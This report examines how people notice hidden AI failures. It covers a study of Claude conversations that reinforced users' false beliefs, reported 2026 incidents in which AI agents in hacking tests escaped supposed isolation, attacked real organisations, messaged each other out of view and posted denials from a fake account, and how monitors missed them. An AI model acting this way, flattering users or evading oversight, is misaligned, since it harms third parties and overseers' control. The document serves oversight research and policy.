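Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Even a rate of 0.076% can involve many people, since it would amount to 76,000 conversations a day out of 100 million.

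The false beliefs usually began with a suspicion the user brought, for example that colleagues or the government were watching them, and the assistant agreed emphatically. The user then built on that agreement and returned for more of it. In conversations about actions, people asked what to say to a partner and appeared to send the assistant's words unchanged.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, they had taken an action that didn't fit their values, often by sending a message the assistant had drafted. Many who sent messages regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me", while most who adopted false beliefs went on believing them. People can tell that something has happened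 when a message sounds wrong or a partner replies angrily, but a false belief feels to them like any other belief.

User ratings followed the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was still above average when a false belief appeared to have taken hold. It was well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, and these users often expressed regret. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore learn of many of the messages users regretted, but would mistake conversations that left users with false beliefs for successful ones.

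This doesn't show that training on ratings makes the problem worse. The team tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, using 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't change the share of such replies much. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because some people may want to be told what to do, and because people rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer.

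The true rates could be higher or lower than reported. The researchers think their rates probably understate real harm, since a user who later regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. But when cases are this rare, a small rate of false alarms can produce much of the count. If the rating model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, that alone would give a rate of 0.05%, about the same as the reported rate of adopted false beliefs. In tests, the model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The narrow confidence intervals around the published rates cover only random sampling error, not the model's mistakes.

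The study has no comparison group either. Some users who came to believe in a conspiracy might have done so without Claude, perhaps with help from a friend or an online forum. Others might have been talked out of it. The researchers saw each conversation separately and couldn't follow anyone over time.

For the same reasons, they couldn't explain why the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Personal topics had become more common, but the share also rose within those topics. Two new models that Anthropic released shortly before the increase are an obvious possible cause, but the rise took months, and a new model's effect should appear almost immediately. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. Another possibility is that the people who give ratings changed. As models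 make fewer plain mistakes, fewer users will complain about them, and personal conversations will make up more of the rated conversations.

Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, studies that follow people across many conversations, and randomised trials. They cite two trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found lasting benefits for well-being. Well-being is a poor guide to whether someone's beliefs are true, so trials would have to check beliefs separately. The trials would also need people who are new to chatbots, because taking the assistant away from existing users would not undo what they had already done on its advice, such as ending a relationship.

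## Incident reports: how long it took people to notice

Researchers who alter a feed or plant an error know what there is to notice, and they can ask people about it straight afterwards. In ordinary work, people often find out only when something goes wrong. Investigators can then check the records to see when the first signs appeared, who saw them, what those people thought they meant and what finally revealed the problem. The cases below come from a Dutch tax office, two AI companies and a British government institute. People took from about three days to about seven years to discover the problems.

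### A risk score without reasons

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, adopted a model that scored each application for the risk that it was inaccurate and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for review. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the score combined several dozen factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials knew that a flagged application had a high score but had no information about why, and they could still label the parents as fraudsters.

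An official who had seen the factors might have noticed how often citizenship came up. Without them, officials could only look for mistakes in the paperwork, and a missing signature was enough for the tax authorities to reclaim everything a family had received. Officials also had little to compare the flagged cases with, because the tax authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically. Suppose three in ten applications contain an error and the model picks families no better than chance. An official who reviews 100 flagged families will find about 30 with errors and may conclude that the model is good at finding them. Judges have the same selective labels problem with the defendants they jail.

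Managers also had a misleading figure. The tax authorities had to show that their anti-fraud methods recovered enough money to cover their costs, and money taken from an innocent family raised that figure as much as money taken from a fraudster.

The parents noticed that something was wrong, but when they asked what information was false or missing, they often got no answer. Neither they nor journalists nor politicians could find out anything meaningful about the model, so a family could not tell whether its case was a clerical error or part of a pattern.

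Other warnings also reached the government. *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, dates one to August 2013, when officials in another ministry objected that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents. Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, described how the tax authorities had stopped payments to several hundred families. This was treated as an isolated case whose problems were already over. Two more reports in March 2020 showed that the trouble was much wider. It had affected tens of thousands of parents, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

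Those warnings were mostly about how harshly the authorities treated parents, and people could have acted on all of them without learning that the model existed. The official finding on nationality came from the Dutch Data Protection Authority in July 2020, seven years after the model was introduced. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the regulator called the processing of applicants' second nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and that its chairman said the tax authority had misled his investigators several times. The parliamentary inquiry had no mandate to examine risk profiles that used nationality.

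The inquiry heard many explanations for the delay. Courts had upheld the authorities' practices for years, several ministries shared responsibility, and officials feared the cost and publicity of admitting a mistake. The House of Representatives committee accepted none of these as an excuse. The court rulings probably reassured people the most, because anyone who doubted the policy could look up a judgment in its favour. This reassurance lasted until October 2019, when the highest administrative court changed its position.

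The model was only part of this scandal, as Amnesty International acknowledges. The law was rigid, and officials also searched by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. At least some staff therefore knew that nationality played a part in fraud checks, so for some of the seven years people may have noticed but said nothing. The Dutch government disputes that asking about citizenship made nationality a risk factor. Amnesty International reasonably replies that a model that scores people by whether they are Dutch is scoring them by nationality.

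### Signs that OpenAI's staff saw but did not connect

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment it believed was isolated. While trying to complete their tasks, AI agents in these tests reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, describes what its staff saw and when.

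| Date | Sign | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response were still unaware of the message exchange in early July |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
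| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of an internal service that agents had overloaded | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, made repairs and let tests resume on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual requests linked to a hacking test | Responders investigated and found the connection on July 20 |

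The intrusion at Hugging Face took place between July 11 and July 13. By then, people at OpenAI had noticed something odd three times. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes this as a failure to act on warnings, which is fair but leaves out how little each group knew of what the others had seen.

The exchange of messages is the clearest example of this. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later counted about 1,200 participating agents and 70,000 messages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The internal team saw some of the exchange in May, and the responders of June 27 worked out that agents were leaving one another messages. Yet in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know that the exchange existed or why it mattered. In the scheme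 that Chin and colleagues borrow from management control theory, the communications network had failed even though the detector had worked.

The advice of June 27 was a different kind of failure, because the people who gave it had the facts. OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, so signs of hacking could easily look like a test going to plan. If such tests set off 100 alerts and only one matters, staff who always let the run continue will be right 99 times. But stopping a test for a day wastes some computing time, while ignoring the one alert that matters can lead to a break-in at another company. A rule of pausing first could therefore be sensible even if 99 out of 100 pauses proved unnecessary.

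On July 5 the sign was much harder to overlook, because a service that people relied on had stopped working. Responders took the service offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. They treated the problem as a security flaw, which it was, but fixing it did not explain why agents were looking for flaws or what they had been telling one another. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were online again the next day.

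Hugging Face's announcement was in some ways the best clue, but OpenAI read it as news about a supplier, and the alert of July 19 didn't change that at first. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the history. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, which made the connection hard to doubt.

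So OpenAI learned of its agents' actions a week after the intrusion ended, a little over three weeks after the June alert and about eight weeks after the first team saw something. The discovery was partly luck, because the activity behind the July 19 alert was directed at OpenAI's own systems and played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that activity, OpenAI might have continued to see itself as a worried customer, at least until Hugging Face asked about the server.

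OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says the automatic checks on its public products would have classified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company had a suitable detector but wasn't using it on the tests where the models had the fewest restrictions. According to Forlini, the monitoring that was in place didn't warn the researchers who ran the tests.

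OpenAI itself is the source for the events of May and June. METR and Redwood Research wrote an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, by which time staff had missed or misread the earlier signs.

OpenAI could still act once it understood what had happened. Its staff reported that it blocked the test on July 20 and shut down the family of research models by July 23. On July 29 it shut down one more version that it had since identified. This falls well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. But for several weeks OpenAI's ability to stop the agents was of little use, because nobody with the authority to do so saw a reason to.

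### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21. Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests on July 23 and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but it got into a real organisation's systems while trying to complete an exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs.

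The clearest signs were in transcripts that Anthropic already had, which included the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. One incident involved four runs of the same exercise, and in each the model eventually wrote that its target was real. Anyone who read one of these transcripts to the end would have had reason to stop the tests. But the runs lasted many hours, and both Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, believed the machines were offline. Anthropic admits that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network records more thoroughly.

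People outside the company didn't raise the alarm either. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. In another incident, automatic security systems at a public software registry removed a harmful package about an hour after the model published it. That protected later users, but Anthropic learned of the package only from its own search.

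The search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had given much of the work to an AI agent because there were so many transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that had also been online. Staff came across these tests in August while collecting material for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently. The fourth incident was in these tests. It dated from January 2026 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

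Anthropic responded with a far wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. According to Anthropic, the scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

This is fairly good evidence that the company's records don't hold dozens of similar cases, but weaker evidence that they hold none. A scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four known incidents about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan, which probably made them easier to find than an unfamiliar one. An incident has to be caught at both stages, so if each stage catches 90% of what reaches it, the scan catches 81%. Claude did the second stage, and may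 have overlooked the same things there that it overlooked during the tests.

Finding four incidents among 481 million transcripts is also weak evidence of how a model behaves once it is in such a situation. In a simulated version of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model from the most serious incident, took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The incidents are probably rare in the records mainly because few tests combined an open connection with a task that led models to use it.

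The transcripts were easier to find than to interpret correctly. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. On that reading, they attacked real targets because the company's own mistake had led them to believe, falsely, that the internet was simulated.

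Anthropic later withdrew this. It now thinks the reasoning was biased towards concluding that nothing was real, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. It also thinks it should not have relied only on what the models wrote when it made strong claims about what they believed.

The change of mind came partly from replaying the Mythos 5 incident. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript and altered the evidence in front of it. If it had attacked only because it believed everything was simulated, clearer signs that the system was real should have stopped it. Those signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they had no meaningful effect on its actions unless the proof was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model single pieces of the same evidence without the rest of the transcript.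 These copies were much more likely to interpret the evidence as a sign that the system was real.

This evidence shows that the simulation story in the transcript was a poor explanation of the model's behaviour, which a person reading the transcript once could not have discovered. It does not settle what the model believed, or whether "belief" is a good word for it.

Replaying also undermined the most encouraging July finding. One model, an internal research version, had stopped its attack after working out that the target was real. This model was the newest of the three, so Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. But when researchers re-ran it from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped by chance the first time.

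Anthropic then checked whether its monitoring would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught such behaviour reliably. A newer kind of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in their July reading, so adding this monitor to the human reviewers would not have helped much in the worst case. The good results should be discounted somewhat, because an incident that has already happened is easier to catch than one nobody has imagined. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and it had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and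 mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

### One hour at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar incident in the same month and dealt with it much faster. It was comparing models on two hacking exercises and had deliberately given them internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unapproved actions against real people and organisations, including trying to get harmful code into a public software project.

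On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testing team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the harmful code. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes. Later that day, the institute cut off all its users' access to the models and briefed other authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

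The institute's alert was easier to interpret than OpenAI's June alert, although responders traced both to hacking tests. A hacking test gives an agent good reasons to scan a network, but hardly any to send data out through an anonymity service. At the institute, the people who knew the test best also looked at the evidence themselves, and they were able to stop it.

They also had the advantage of a recent warning. OpenAI had disclosed its incident a week earlier, so anyone testing such agents in late July had just read about what could go wrong. The same alert might have produced a slower response in June, so comparing the two organisations can't show how much of the difference was due to better procedures and how much to the warning.

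The hour is also measured only from the alert. The behaviour had begun on July 25, up to three days before anyone at the institute knew about it. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring picked up the traffic after the fact, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. If the agent had not used Tor, the discovery could have taken longer.

Meanwhile, people outside the institute were noticing what it had missed. A maintainer of the software project refused the code. Another outsider opened it in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware. The agent then posted denials and a supporting review from a second account it had made up. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a timeline from the institute's technical paper that places the warning within a run lasting 34.5 hours. Both outsiders judged the code correctly because they could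 examine it and were used to distrusting contributions from unknown accounts. But they didn't know that an AI system had written it for a government test, so they couldn't alert the one organisation able to stop the agent.

The institute thinks the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. It is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed.

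### Incidents that nobody has found

The number of incidents that come to light depends on how many there are and how hard people look. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute reported incidents of their own within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, and Axios mentions that Meta did too. Anthropic's cases dated from January and April onwards, and it found them because someone else's disclosure had prompted it to look, so the cluster of reports doesn't show that AI agents suddenly became more dangerous in July. A developer that has never searched its records has no incidents to report, and outsiders can't tell it apart from one that searched carefully and found nothing.

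The delays in these reports are also likely to be shorter than typical delays. If ten incidents happened in July 2026, and people discovered five after a week and five after two years, anyone who studied the subject that December would know only of the first five and would calculate an average delay of one week. The true average would be about a year. The record can include the seven-year delay in the Dutch case because the model went into use at least seven years ago.

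Most of these incidents also came to light through a side effect. An internal service failed, a company had already cancelled the credentials that OpenAI asked it to cancel, and an agent used a conspicuous network. An agent that reached the internet, read a few pages and did no damage might have left only a line in a transcript. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways applies here, since OpenAI responded much more strongly to the service failure on July 4 than to the less obvious signs before it.

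Case reports also don't show how often people saw similar signs and were right to ignore them. A reader who knows the outcome will find the June 27 alert hard to miss, but the people on call saw it among their other work. To judge their decision fairly, one would need to know how many similar alerts had been false alarms. Old records may not be good enough to show this. The House of Representatives inquiry found that the ministries had kept their information so poorly that, even after questioning witnesses under oath, it did not think it had a complete picture.

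A gradual, passive loss of control may never produce an incident to report, because an investigation has to start from an event, such as a break-in or a family losing its allowance.

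## Trials of ways to make a hidden gap visible

An organisation can check whether its people are missing something without waiting for an incident. It can plant errors and count how many they catch, tell them how they did, have them work without the system occasionally, or let outsiders look. Each remedy restores part of what people need in order to notice: a baseline, a signal, a correct reading of that signal, or the power to act on it.

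### Planting known errors

The checker in the earlier example found 30 errors in the new model's 1,000 answers, but she didn't know what share of the errors that was. Suppose a colleague now mixes 50 known errors into the batch without telling her which they are. She finds 15 of them, a catch rate of 30%. If she is equally good at finding the real ones, then

real errors ≈ real errors found / catch rate = 30 / 0.30 = 100

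That is far more than the 38 she had estimated, and it means that she missed about 70.

But 50 planted errors is a small sample. Finding 15 of them is compatible with a true catch rate of 19% to 44% (a 95% interval), which implies roughly 70 to 160 real errors. The range should be a little wider, because chance also affects how many real errors she finds. If she found 150 out of 500 planted errors, the range would shrink to about 90 to 115. But planting 500 would make a large share of the batch wrong, which might make her more alert than usual. Her colleague could instead spread the planting over several months, if the company keeps the same model during that time.

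The method's main weakness is that it works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the colleague plants obvious mistakes and she finds 40 of the 50, her measured catch rate will be 80%, and the test will seem to confirm her original, mistaken estimate of 38 errors.

Many airports have long used this method to test officers who screen baggage X-rays. Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. An officer who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software inserted the item. If it did, the officer checks the bag again without it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years.

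The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, which let the researchers check the scores against a more realistic test. Officers who found more planted images also found more of the smuggled items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing. But officers found 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who finds 90% of planted images shouldn't be expected to find 90% of real threats.

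A difference of that size matters a lot for estimating how many errors people miss. Suppose a checker catches 90% of planted errors but 79% of real ones. If there are 100 real errors, she finds 79. Using the 90% rate, she estimates that there were 88 and that she missed nine, when she missed 21. Planted errors are more useful for comparing checkers or tracking a team over time.

Even comparing groups of officers takes many test images. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 images per officer before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers, which is enough for this purpose. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 80%, which took 214 images on average. By the last six months, scores had risen so high that they no longer separated good officers from very good ones, so reaching 80%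 took 324 images, and 82% of officers had seen fewer than that. The data can't show whether the officers had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images.

Planted images can also look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 officers on 600 images from an airport's system. About one in six images had a visible flaw. Officers found items more easily when they lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, but a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe was no easier to find. Without the odd angles, officers at that airport would have missed an estimated 12.8% of planted items instead of 11.7%. This effect is small, so artificial-looking images probably explain only part of the difference between planted and smuggled items.

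Realistic errors are harder to produce for AI output than for baggage, because people know what a gun looks like but have no list of the mistakes they overlook. Mistakes discovered long after someone approved them are probably the best material, although they are a biased sample because somebody eventually found them. An artificial test can mislead badly. Wen and colleagues found that a method that had passed one on sabotaged code failed on their model.

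Planting errors also gives airport officers practice and a reason to stay alert. This helps because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear, and real bombs almost never do. But it also means that a catch rate measured during a test may not hold once the planting stops. Officers may also assume that a bag is safe once the software shows that it contains no planted item. Finally, somebody has to remove every planted error afterwards. The airport's software does this automatically, but a hospital that plants a false finding in a patient's report needs to be very sure that the finding will be removed.

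Two checkers can produce a similar estimate without any planted errors. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The first caught 12 of the 40 that the second found, or 30%. If the first also caught 30% of all the errors, its 30 again imply a total of about 100. This works only if the two search independently and don't tend to catch the same errors. If they have the same blind spots, their lists might share 24 errors, and the estimate would fall to 50.

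### Telling people how they did

Planted errors give an organisation a baseline, but people may also need help to notice the signals in their own work. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports an August 2026 experiment that tested whether feedback on how people use an AI assistant would help. Participants first practised fraction arithmetic, and most groups had an assistant that gave a complete answer only when asked for one. They then took a test without the assistant.

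Some participants saw a short note after each practice problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to watch for in their own understanding. In other groups, participants earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
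|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reduced points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Among the 558 people with an assistant, those who got feedback asked for full answers about five percentage points less often and scored about five points higher on the test. The interval for the score gain runs from −0.1 to 10.7, so the evidence is fairly weak. Feedback seems to have worked mainly by interrupting the habit of asking for full answers. After asking for one, people without feedback asked for the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback.

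The feedback didn't make people better judges of their own ability. Across all 704 participants, the feedback groups predicted their test scores no more accurately than the others. Among the 401 who got some answers right and some wrong, feedback didn't make confidence a better guide to which answers were right. This may be because the researchers had instructed the language model that wrote the feedback notes never to comment on whether an answer was right, so the notes described how people had worked but not how well. All participants also saw the correct solution after each problem, which may have left little for the notes to add. This result could satisfy a school that wants its pupils to practise more, but not a hospital that relies on its doctors to recognise when their skills have slipped.

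Feedback did improve self-assessment in another experiment. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. Half of the participants learned the answer after every pair, and the rest only at the end. Those who received immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. Guessing would give 50%.

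Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt surest, and were right less than half of the time. They seem to have relied on false assumptions, for example that AI writes in a stiff, formal style and that the more readable passage must be the human one. With feedback, people did well when they were very confident. Feedback changed which answers people felt sure about rather than making them more cautious overall, since both groups were about equally confident on average.

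This kind of training requires someone who knows the right answer and can give it quickly. A teacher who accuses a student of using AI, for example, may never find out whether the accusation was fair. What people learn may also become outdated, because newer models may lack the features that give GPT-4o away. In any case, 65% accuracy is too low to justify accusing anyone. Questions of opinion have no right answer to train on, so this remedy can't help people notice that an assistant has changed their views. Warnings, the obvious substitute, failed in the writing experiments.

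### Keeping a comparison alive

Once a company has given all its staff an AI system, it can no longer compare them with people who work without it. It can keep the comparison by switching the system off for a random selection of cases. For example, a hospital could turn off its polyp-detection tool for one in ten colonoscopies. The selection needs to be random because staff who can choose will keep the tool for the work they least want to do unaided, as the programmers in METR's study did.

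Few trials seem to have tested random withdrawal as a permanent policy, and its results would be easy to misread. Suppose that doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients without an AI tool and in 30% with it. Two years later, they have lost some skill and find adenomas in only 22% of patients without the tool, but still in 30% with it. The tool's measured benefit has grown from two percentage points to eight, although patients are no better off. A manager who looked only at the difference would conclude that the tool had improved. To see the decline in skill, the hospital would also need to track the unassisted rate over time, starting before the tool is introduced. Researchers face the same problem when they switch off a feed's algorithm after it has already changed whom people follow.

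It also takes many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital needs about 820 unassisted colonoscopies from before the fall and as many from after it. If it performs 5,000 a year and withholds the tool from a tenth of them, collecting the second group will take more than a year and a half. If the tool raises detection by five points, about 41 patients in that group will leave with an adenoma that the tool would have helped to find. Some hospitals will reasonably refuse to withhold the tool. They could instead test doctors on recorded examinations with known results, which puts no patient at risk. But doctors know when they are taking a test, and a recording doesn't show how well they handle the instrument.

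Regular unassisted work can also preserve skill, which is why Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control in every shift. The fractions experiment gives this idea little support. Participants who lost points for seeking help used the assistant on 23% fewer problems than those with ordinary access, but they did no better on the test. Even those who practised without AI did not do significantly better than those who had it. But the experiment was a single session of arithmetic, so it can't show how years of assisted work would affect a radiologist's skill.

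Restrictions can also backfire. *Designing Against Deskilling* reviews earlier research indicating that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and that people may get around the limits if an unrestricted assistant is available. If staff use a chatbot on their phones on the days when they are supposed to work alone, the company loses both the practice and the comparison that those days were meant to provide.

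Measured outcomes are a better guide than self-reports, since the programmers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster. But someone has to decide in advance what to measure, pay to collect the data and wait for the results. People may also start trying to score well on the measure instead of doing the job well. According to Buser and colleagues, some airports reward or penalise officers based on how many planted images they find, which gives officers a reason to learn what planted images look like.

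### What the EU will require of overseers

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, policing and medical devices. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to safely stop the system with a button or something similar.

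Most of this concerns reading signals and having the power to act. Article 14 does not explicitly require a baseline measurement of how many of a system's errors its overseers catch. On automation bias, it asks only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency. Even 20 hours of training did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from bad advice.

Under a stricter provision, if a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them would accept 70% of false matches. Both would accept 49% if their mistakes are unrelated, but up to 70% if they find the same faces confusing. National or EU lawmakers can waive the rule for police, border and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

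None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for uses such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies shouldn't count on another delay, because the new dates don't depend on whether technical standards are ready.

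Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes a member of the European Parliament who called this exemption a loophole while the postponement was still under negotiation. A former negotiator of the Act told Soares that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside the law indefinitely. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that would significantly change the design.

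Such rules may do harm even when everyone follows them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms, when the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. It argued that the policies then make matters worse, because a government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

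The Dutch childcare case partly fits this description. Officials reviewed the flagged applications, which made the process look more careful than it was. But they never learned why the model had flagged a family. A rule like Article 14 could help here, because it would require a system whose output officials could interpret.

There are other reasons to want the rules. Some overseers improve on the algorithm, like the one judge in ten whose overrides beat it on accuracy and fairness. The power to stop a system is also valuable even if people seldom know when to use it, because a warning may come from elsewhere. Staff at the AI Security Institute could end their tests within an hour because someone had given them the authority and the means.

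Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then to submit this case for public approval. Article 14 of the EU AI Act could support part of this proposal. It requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and a regulator could ask for proof in the form of a measured rate at which overseers catch the system's errors. If regulators instead accept that someone has been assigned to oversee the system and can stop it, Green's criticism will apply in full to the Act.

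### Letting outsiders look

Outside auditors could provide a baseline independent of the organisation they examine. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business promised to hire such auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator who checks it from outside, and a board committee that receives the reports.

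On December 3, the White House announced dates for some of these steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors may start work a month before the standards are agreed. That may do no harm if the auditors help write the standards, but until then each company and its auditor will have to decide what counts as a pass.

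The accord is voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although President Trump called it morally binding. The accord also specifies no common auditor or testing method. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose one who asks easy questions, and without a common method outsiders will find it hard to compare results.

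The EU has taken a different approach, in which auditors don't have to depend on a company's goodwill. Its amending regulation allows the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, to order companies under its supervision to give it access to their systems and explain them. The office can also appoint independent auditors to help it, require companies to keep relevant records, and fine those that don't comply.

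In either case, the value of an audit depends on what the auditor can see. The incidents of 2026 suggest that summaries would not be enough. OpenAI's staff had seen several early signs, but an auditor given only the conclusions of each internal investigation would have read that responders traced the June alert to a hacking test and treated the July alert as a security flaw. To connect the two, the auditor would need the original alerts, the transcripts behind them and a record of who knew what. The auditor would also need to choose which period to examine, which METR and Redwood Research could not do in OpenAI's case.

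Reading transcripts at random would achieve little. An auditor who read 10,000 of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would have roughly one chance in 12,000 of finding any of the four known incidents. Testing the company's own detectors by staging incidents, without warning the staff who monitor for them, would be more productive. If the monitors catch all of 20 staged incidents, the auditor can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 86% of incidents of that kind. As with planted errors, the auditor would learn little about incidents that are harder to recognise than the staged ones. Any AI model used to design the staged incidents should probably come from a different developer, since a related model may overlook the same things.

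Auditors would also need evidence about the people who oversee the system. They could ask for the share of past alerts that were false and for results from before the system was in use. They could also have someone press the stop button during a drill and time how long the system takes to halt. To find out whether a chat assistant has changed its users' opinions, they would need a randomised comparison or a record of what those users thought beforehand, and a company can't provide either if it never collected the data.

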